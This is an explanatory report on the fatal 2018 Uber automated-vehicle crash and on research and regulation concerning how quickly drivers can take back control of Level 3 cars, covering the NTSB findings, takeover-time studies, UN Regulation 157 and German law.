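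The pilots of the 737 MAX had to make sense of several alerts at once, but Vasquez got only one alert about the danger, a fifth of a second before the impact. According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, with no human fallback. But during testing, Vasquez had to watch the road the whole time, as a driver must with Level 2 automation.

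### From first detection to impact

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and walking from the central reservation towards the car's lane. The software then reclassified her again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
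| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Staying still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
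| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez began to steer, which disengaged the system |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

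The software failed to predict Herzberg's path partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, which erased the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then based its prediction on what objects of the new type usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

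Uber knew that people crossed roads this way and trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

### One second without braking

Uber called the delay before emergency braking "action suppression". The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of gravitational acceleration, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second, during which it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software sent no alert when the second began.

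According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it worried about false alarms. The unfinished software might detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. This concern was reasonable because sudden braking can lead to a rear-end crash. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether hard braking caused any of these.

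After the second was up, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber limited how fast braking could change, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, and the emergency began only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake to lessen an impact, and raised the limit on changes in braking to 20 metres per second cubed. With all three changes, the impact speed would have been nearer 23 mph.

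Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it made these changes. But Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this doesn't show how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

### Why Volvo's safety systems were off

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons: the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

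Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

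These results come from the manufacturer and assume the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber had solved both technical problems by December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, and the two systems have run together in its tests since then.

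### Whether the car alerted Vasquez

According to the final report, the software sent no alert when it detected the emergency, but it was designed to sound one when it could no longer avoid a collision, and did so 0.2 seconds before impact. Early accounts said that the car gave no alert at all. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) quotes the preliminary investigation report: "The system is not designed to alert the operator."

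The alert almost certainly made no difference. Vasquez had already looked up about a second before impact, so the sound can't have drawn her eyes to the road. She began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert started, faster than people normally react, so she was probably responding to the sight of Herzberg.

The car's other alerts gave more notice. For example, when the car was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an alert before it stopped driving itself and a second one if the operator didn't take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, it had alerted Vasquez that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Uber had built a working way to get the operator's attention but didn't use it for the situation where the car most depended on her.

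### Vasquez's work and Uber's supervision

Vasquez had been a test operator since June 2017 and had completed Uber's three-week training. She had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's rules banned phones and required her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake.

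On the night of the crash, her account with a video service began streaming a television show at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. A camera in the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

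Vasquez told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's data showed no sign that she had been using it.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. This allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB objected that the operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the operator using a phone.

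Uber could have found out about the phone from its own camera. Managers said they checked the videos occasionally, usually after somebody reported a problem, but Uber couldn't document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones through these checks, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

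### Automation complacency

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less well than they should, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found complacency in simulated factories, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to be worse when the automation is more reliable, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

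Complacency may explain why Vasquez felt safe looking away for 26 seconds, though it explains the rest of her behaviour less well. Her attention did not simply fade during a long watch, because she had been streaming the show since before the car left Uber's premises. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention therefore seems less relevant, even though the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes.

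### What an earlier alert could have changed

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the bend the car was leaving when its radar first detected her, because drivers seldom look beyond their own lane on a curve. Full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun by about two seconds before impact. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, which left 1.9 seconds to notice her and start braking.

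That deadline is cautious. It subtracts the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time the car would have taken to reach Herzberg at a steady speed, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at that speed in 2.1 seconds. In theory, the car could have begun full braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when action suppression began, would have been too late for almost any driver to stop. Volvo's warning at 2.5 seconds would have left between 0.5 and 1.4 seconds to start braking, depending on which deadline is right. The braking times in Hansman's slides suggest that hardly any drivers would brake within half a second, but about half would within 1.4 seconds. Even braking too late to stop might have helped, because Herzberg needed only a little more time to walk clear.

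Vasquez might have been slower than those drivers because she was looking at her phone. If she had again taken three seconds to respond, as she did when the software disengaged, she would have needed the alert between four and five seconds before impact. This suggests that "several seconds" would have had to mean at least four, though one response to a different kind of alert is weak evidence.

At that point, Uber's software had detected an object but did not expect it to enter the car's lane. Alerting the operator to every such object would have produced constant false alarms, as earlier alerts usually do because they rest on less certain predictions. Uber could instead have alerted the operator when the software repeatedly reclassified the object, since something it couldn't identify was in the road ahead. Such an alert might have sounded about three seconds before impact. Operators might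 have stopped responding to these alerts, however, if the software also reclassified harmless objects often.

A more promising alert would have monitored Vasquez instead of the road, so the software would not have had to recognise Herzberg. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact. If she had responded at once, a chime after three seconds would have made her look up about two seconds earlier than she did. It would also have sounded repeatedly before then, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor could by then have had a report of her 26-second glance on the previous lap.

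### The investigators and the prosecutors

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of operators
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency

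The board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing with an operator on board, and the board recommended that the state start requiring it.

By regulation, the board does not assign fault, so this ranking of causes does not divide blame. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber as well as to Vasquez, because the company had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

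In March 2019, before the final report came out, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office had taken the case because of a possible conflict of interest in the county where Herzberg died. As Wamsley reports, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that the office's letter did not exonerate the company or put its conduct beyond criticism. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

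Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she accepted a plea agreement in July 2023, with three years of supervised probation. KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* notes that the original charge carried a prison sentence of at least a year. Under the agreement, her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

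### Neglect and predictable inattention

Because of the plea, no jury weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's. The case against her is strong. Watching the road was her main task, Uber had trained her for it, and she knew the company banned phones. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment. Her duty did not depend on getting an alert, so the lack of one did not release her from it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly, but an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

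Uber can be faulted for relying on one person's unbroken attention when it had good reason to expect lapses. Decades of research had shown that people monitor reliable automation badly, and Uber had caught 18 of its own operators with phones. It still removed the second operator, rarely checked the videos, and switched off Volvo's systems. It also left the emergency response to the operator but did not send an alert when the emergency began.

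These arguments are compatible because Vasquez and Uber can share responsibility. She streamed a television show, and Uber depended on her alone even though it could predict inattention. Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she controlled whether she watched the road. But she had no say in the software's braking limits, the number of people in the car or how often managers checked the videos, and only she was convicted of a crime.

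## Takeover requests in cars and the time drivers need

Unlike Vasquez, the driver of a Level 3 car is allowed to look away, so the takeover request has to bring back someone who may not have looked at the road for several minutes. Researchers have run 200 or more experiments to find out how long drivers need to resume control, according to De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*

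Nearly all of these studies used driving simulators, because few Level 3 cars exist and surprising a distracted driver with an obstacle on a real motorway would be dangerous. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, name only three companies that had sold a Level 3 system by August 2025: Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Some manufacturers have since paused theirs because of weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work, according to Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*.

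### A typical experiment

*“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) was the model for many later studies. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees did a visually demanding task on a screen while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road unless it alerted them.

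After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the participants were then 5 seconds from the crash (about 167 metres), and the other half were 7 seconds away (about 233 metres). The researchers timed when each person looked up from the task, looked at the road, touched the wheel and first deliberately steered or braked, defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10 per cent. They also measured how hard the car then braked or swerved. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and got no alert.

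| Average | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Strongest acceleration after a takeover | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

People with less time reacted more than a second sooner, but they did not drive better. More of them braked, which Gold and colleagues take as a sign that they needed time to decide what to do. Three made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The middle lane was empty, so the best response was to check it and steer into it, as most of the manual drivers did.

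A fast reaction can still be a poor one, because the first movement of the wheel or pedal shows only that the driver has started to act. Someone who has been looking at a screen doesn't know what is behind or beside the car, and with too little time has to steer before finding out. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority of the participants who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, and a car in the blind spot could have led to a second crash.

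Takeover drivers who had 7 seconds still braked and swerved about twice as hard as manual drivers who had 5, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been away from the task. The difference in acceleration between the two takeover groups was not statistically significant, but after exclusions the groups had only 15 and 13 drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the extra time.

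### When there is no hurry

Most handovers in a Level 3 car should be less urgent, such as when the car approaches its exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this kind of handover in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph. Takeover requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, with no hazard ahead.

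Claims Journal reports that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with a newspaper were slower on average and varied more. The slowest response is striking because the drivers got requests so often that they must have expected the next one, though they had no reason to hurry. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues estimate that removing time pressure adds 2.1 to 3.5 seconds for the median driver, depending on what else the driver is doing.

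Eriksson and Stanton warned against using experiments on emergencies to set the time budget for routine handovers. A driver who gets 7 seconds' notice of a motorway exit may brake harshly or swerve, which is acceptable to avoid a crash but creates a danger in a routine handover.

### What lengthens and shortens a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. To isolate single causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

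| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
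| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a light alone* | −1.41 s |

*Four or five studies only.

The first row means that drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. It would therefore be a mistake to read a long takeover time as a sign that the driver couldn't respond faster, or to design for the shortest possible time.

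Takeover time depends much more on what drivers are holding than on what they are looking at. Putting down a phone and moving the arms to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a request could be urgent, and suggest a fixed screen instead. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers choose to respond promptly despite slower reflexes.

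The averages leave out anyone who did not respond at all, which sometimes happened, so they make drivers look somewhat faster than they were.

### Why the average is the wrong guide

An average of 2.72 seconds seems to fit easily into 10 seconds, the time that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers, according to Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, and the minimum under UN rules. But takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. The following figures are invented, but have this typical shape. Suppose that 1,000 drivers get a request, and that their average time to a first deliberate action is 4.5 seconds:

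| Time to first action | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 83 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 417 |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 291 |
| 6 to 8 seconds | 126 |
| 8 to 10 seconds | 50 |
| 10 to 15 seconds | 29 |
| Over 15 seconds | 4 |

With a fixed time budget of 10 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time, 33 drivers are too late. If drivers also need 2 seconds to steer or brake after their first action, 83 are too late. With a budget equal to the average, about 400 would be too late.

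A small increase in the average takeover time can come with a large increase in the number of drivers who take over too late. Suppose all 1,000 drivers are reading, and each therefore takes 50% longer. The average rises by a little over 2 seconds, to 6.8 seconds, but the number who miss the 10-second deadline rises from 33 to about 150.

A driver who misses the deadline will not necessarily crash, because a Level 3 car should then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. Still, a driver in the bottom rows may have done nothing wrong. She may have been reading, as the car allowed, and begun to respond as soon as the alert sounded, but taken 12 seconds to put the book away, look around and take the wheel. She would have failed in her role responsibility, but the manufacturer chose a deadline that some careful drivers would predictably miss. In the University of Southampton's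 *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton says the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times, which an average or median does not show.

There is no agreed figure for how much time drivers need to take over. Hua and colleagues conclude that 10 seconds is often enough for drivers doing something undemanding, but that drivers may need more if an obstacle appears suddenly or they are absorbed in a task.

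### Sound, vibration and staged requests

A light alone is a poor takeover request because a driver looking elsewhere can miss it. Once a request includes sound or vibration, further refinements save little time. In an experiment in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 seconds with sound, 2.18 with vibration and 1.95 with all three together.

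Zhang and colleagues found that takeover requests showing where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, though they might help drivers respond better. They suggest that training drivers and giving them enough time now helps more than adding new kinds of signal.

For a planned handover, the system can spread the request over several stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared this with a single request in a simulator study with 32 participants and handovers at motorway exits. The staged request gave information, then a warning, then a command. Some participants got it as speech, some as moving graphics and some as both. With the staged request, participants were faster to look at the road and take over, felt better prepared, trusted the system more and reported less mental effort.

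The benefits were largest for women and for drivers who did not begin to take over until the command. Both differences are uncertain because the groups came from a sample of only 32 people. The larger benefit for late responders is plausible, though, because drivers who seemed to ignore the early stages may have been using them to finish a sentence or glance at the road.

Wiczorek and colleagues found that people ignored most yellow warnings from graded alarms, but those warnings were usually false. The first stage of a takeover request before a motorway exit is always true, because the exit is certain to come, so drivers have less reason to ignore it. A staged request for an obstacle that might not be there would be much more like the yellow warnings.

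### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

Another remedy for the slow tail is to give slower drivers more time. From a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues propose the following rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The prediction would depend on the driver, what the driver is doing and the traffic. The buffer gives the driver time to handle the situation well once they have taken over.

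In the invented example, about 150 of the 1,000 readers missed a 10-second deadline. Giving readers 15 seconds would bring that number back to 33. Liang and colleagues argue that giving everybody 15 seconds, though simpler, can do harm. They describe an upside-down U, in which results improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and pay less attention. The curve is a qualitative summary of many studies, so it doesn't show at how many seconds the decline begins.

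The scheme also needs a way to recognise in advance which drivers will be slow to take over. If the system mistakes a driver who is reading for one who is watching the road, it gives that driver the shorter time budget. Such mistakes matter most for the drivers the scheme is supposed to protect.

Whatever a system predicts about the driver, it cannot give more warning than its own foresight allows. At 120 km/h, it must recognise a problem 500 metres ahead to give the driver a 15-second budget. Liang therefore limits her proposal to planned, low-urgency handovers, such as the end of a motorway zone, roadworks or severe weather, and leaves sudden obstacles to automatic responses.

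De Winter and colleagues direct this criticism at the whole field, including their own earlier work. They argue that a car whose sensors can reliably detect an obstacle 233 metres ahead should be able to brake or steer around it, and that it is unclear why it would hand a potentially lethal situation to a distracted person. For an exit or roadworks, maps could provide 20 seconds' warning or more. A time budget of 5 to 7 seconds suits neither case well. They suspect that it became standard partly because it is convenient for researchers, since a shorter budget makes some participants crash, which spoils the data, and a longer one makes response times too varied to compare easily.

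### Mistaking who is driving

A takeover request works only if the driver knows their role before and after the request. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing. Researchers first studied it in aircraft, where a pilot might think the autopilot was still holding an altitude after it had switched to another mode.

Dutch officials are considering whether to include such problems in the approval of new cars, and the research organisation TNO developed and piloted a method of testing for them. In its report, *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues trace mode confusion to three causes:

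- The driver misreads the car's behaviour. For example, the car slows on a hill, and the driver thinks that it has reacted to traffic ahead.
- The driver has wrong beliefs about what the system can do, such as that it detects obstacles equally well in heavy rain.
- The driver misjudges what a limitation means for safety, and looks away from the road while using a system that cannot handle a difficult merge.

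None of these requires a broken part. TNO therefore used an engineering standard for dangers that arise while a system works as designed.

The risk of mode confusion grows when one car offers both Level 2 and Level 3. A driver who believes that Level 3 is on when the car is at Level 2 doesn't know that they have a duty to watch the road. Nobody may be watching, and the system may not send a takeover request before a hazard. Mode confusion can also occur after a driver responds correctly to a request. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road research that found it after drivers had left Level 3.

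TNO's three causes explain how confusion can arise, but not how often it does, which is hard to measure. A slow takeover may be a symptom of confusion, tiredness or inattention, and questionnaires depend on drivers understanding the questions and judging themselves accurately. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that researchers usually have to combine several methods.

### From simulators to real roads

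Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a thesis at Chalmers University in Sweden, reports four experiments on a test track and public roads. The experiments used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly controls a machine that appears automatic.

Every participant who experienced automated driving responded to the takeover requests and dealt with the events that followed. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor driving reported in simulator studies. She says simulators may exaggerate these problems because people take more risks when they know they can't be hurt, the picture and movement are less realistic, and researchers choose the more dangerous scenarios that simulators allow.

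Her results don't refute Gold's, however, because her requests came before the hazard appeared, while his came as it appeared. Her results suggest that people cope well if the request comes early enough, but they don't show that people would cope on a real road with 5 seconds and a crash ahead.

Pipkorn also compared automated driving with assisted driving. The assisted drivers had to supervise a highly reliable system and got no alert before an object appeared in their path, and a notable number of them crashed into it. When an automated system sent a takeover request before the same event, no driver crashed. Drivers who had been allowed to look away did better than drivers who were supposed to be watching, which Pipkorn credits to the clear and timely request. The supervising drivers were in much the same position as Vasquez.

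Pipkorn's road results show that for up to 15 seconds after a request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary driving, because they were also looking at things such as the instrument display. A driver can therefore take control within 10 seconds and still not be watching the road properly.

Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers testing automated cars in California. Such test cars carry trained safety drivers who are supposed to be alert, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary drivers and can't be applied to someone reading a newspaper.

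Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a Wizard-of-Oz car in real traffic jams. They mostly kept watching the traffic, although the instructions allowed them to look away. If ordinary drivers did the same, Level 3 would be safer than its rules require, but also less useful. But the assessors were experts on a short ride, and the researchers had asked them to describe aloud what they noticed, which would encourage anyone to keep looking.

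### Sleep, rare requests and silence

A driver who uses a Level 3 car every day may get used to it and doze off. The experiments can show little about this because they are short. Among those for which de Winter and colleagues could find a driving time, the average was 51 minutes, including practice, and half lasted 36 minutes or less. Zhang and colleagues found a delay of 1.19 seconds for drivers with their eyes closed, but a person with closed eyes may be wide awake. Hua and colleagues cite studies that have documented drivers sleeping, leaving their seat or driving drunk while using such systems.

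The experiments also provide little evidence about how drivers respond to very rare requests. Many participants got several requests in one session, and the second takeover was about a second faster than the first. A driver who gets an urgent request after a year without one might be slower than any of these averages, but testing this would require a very long experiment.

The slowest responses are rare too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show what time budget is safe. They point out that a crash may depend on a response beyond the 99.999th percentile, meaning one slower than 99,999 out of 100,000. Even a single experiment with all 4,556 of their participants would have been far too small to measure responses that rare.

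Most of the research covers cases where the system detects its own limits and asks the driver to take over. In the meta-analysis, 93 per cent of the takeover times followed a request. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 occasions when test cars on American roads stopped driving themselves, and in about three-quarters of them a person had intervened first. They call for more research on these silent failures, where a longer time budget does not help because the system never sends a request.

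## Laws that move responsibility at the takeover request

Researchers have not agreed on how long drivers need to take over, but engineers have to design a Level 3 car around some figure. The United Nations chose 10 seconds in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without supervision. The first version (United Nations, 2020) took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. They may now drive at up to 130 km/h, but only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

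The regulation governs what the car does, but national laws determine who pays or faces prosecution when the driver doesn't respond in the few seconds after a takeover request, and those consequences differ between countries.

### From the first check to a standstill

The car has to monitor its driver the whole time, because a takeover request is no use to an empty seat. The regulation calls the request a transition demand and sets out these steps:

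| Step | When it happens | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver missing | Out of the seat for more than 1 second, or seat belt undone | Send a takeover request |
| Driver unavailable | Fewer than two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds | Warn at once, and send a takeover request within 15 seconds if the driver still doesn't react |
| Takeover request | Driver missing or unavailable, a limit ahead, or a fault | Show a visual signal with sound or vibration, switch off entertainment on its screens, and keep driving |
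| Escalation | No later than 4 seconds into the request | Strengthen the signal and include vibration |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | No response, normally 10 seconds into the request at the earliest | Brake to a standstill with hazard lights on |

The signs that a driver is available can be small, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch on a control that only the driver uses, so a driver reading a newspaper would normally count as available. The system should classify a driver who falls asleep as unavailable, but it can take up to 30 seconds to do so. After that come 15 seconds of warning and at least 10 seconds of takeover request. At 130 km/h the car covers almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. The car is still driving itself, so the delay does harm only if something happens that the car can't handle.

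For a limit that is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must send the request early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during a 10-second request. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres, so the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit. For unexpected problems, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must send the request as soon as it detects them.

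The regulation sets the earliest time the minimal risk manoeuvre can start, but not the latest. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may start immediately. Drivers can still take over while the car is slowing down, which makes the 10-second limit less harsh than it looks. In the invented example of 1,000 drivers, 33 took more than 10 seconds to act, but only 4 took more than 15. A car at 60 km/h needs at least four seconds to stop, so many of the slow drivers could take over before it stopped.

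If a driver answers the request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This reduces the risk that the driver takes control before seeing what is happening, but doesn't remove it, because a driver who steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough while holding the wheel also switches the system off.

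If nobody takes over, the car should stop where the risk is lowest. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. A slower system may lack this ability and stop in its own lane.

The 10-second figure may not apply to every future Level 3 car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

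### When there is no time for a request

A car can't give ten seconds' notice if a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, so the regulation makes the car responsible for handling sudden dangers. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, using its full braking power if necessary. It may swerve if that is at least as safe.

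The required sensor range reflects this division of labour. A car approved for 130 km/h must detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead. That is enough for the car to brake for itself, since it needs about 130 metres to stop when decelerating at 5 metres per second squared. But the car covers 150 metres in about four seconds, and giving a driver 10 seconds' notice would require a range of 361 metres.

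These rules exclude the kind of emergency handover that De Winter and colleagues criticised and that Uber's test car in Tempe depended on.

The system may also weaken or suppress the driver's steering or braking if it would cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. Inagaki and Sheridan defended this kind of machine authority. A court would need to know that a driver could turn the wheel and have little effect on where the car goes.

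### What the data recorder can prove

Every car with such a system must have a data recorder that logs whether the driver or the system was in control. It stores each activation and deactivation, each takeover request and the reason for it, the start of any emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, any suppression of the driver's input, and any collision the car detects. Each entry includes the date, time and software version. Investigators must be able to read the entries through a standard port, even after a serious crash and without the car's main power.

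A driver's claim that the car never asked her to take over is very hard to believe if the log contains a request at 17:20:05, a minimal risk manoeuvre at 17:20:15 and no deactivation in between. The log can also protect a driver by showing that the system was on when the car hit something, or that the request came one second before the impact.

The recorder can't show whether the driver had enough time. It doesn't have to record where the driver was looking, what the sensors detected, the earlier warning to an unavailable driver, or the escalation after four seconds. Its clock only has to be accurate to within a second either way, so two entries 10 seconds apart could be for events 8 seconds apart. A separate event data recorder stores physical details of a crash, such as speed. Together, the two recorders can establish the order of events fairly well, but a court still has to decide whether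 the driver's response was reasonable.

### Germany's duty to take over immediately

German law has covered Level 3 cars since 2017. A person who switches the system on remains the driver even while the car steers itself, according to section 1a of the Road Traffic Act as the legal publisher Haufe prints it. Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes two situations in which the driver must take over immediately:

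- The system requests it.
- The driver recognises, or ought to recognise, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

Because of the second situation, the driver keeps some responsibility even when the system has not issued a takeover request. A driver absorbed in a book may not notice that the lane markings have disappeared, but she would have trouble justifying why she kept reading while a burst tyre shook the car violently.

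A Deutscher Bundestag paper explains that "immediately" means without culpable hesitation, which courts must judge case by case, rather than within a fixed number of seconds. The law also sets no fixed time for the car, which must leave the driver "sufficient" time. While the law was still a draft, the German consumer federation vzbv objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that it did not define a timely request. The UN regulation later specified how much time the car must give the driver, but not how quickly the driver must react.

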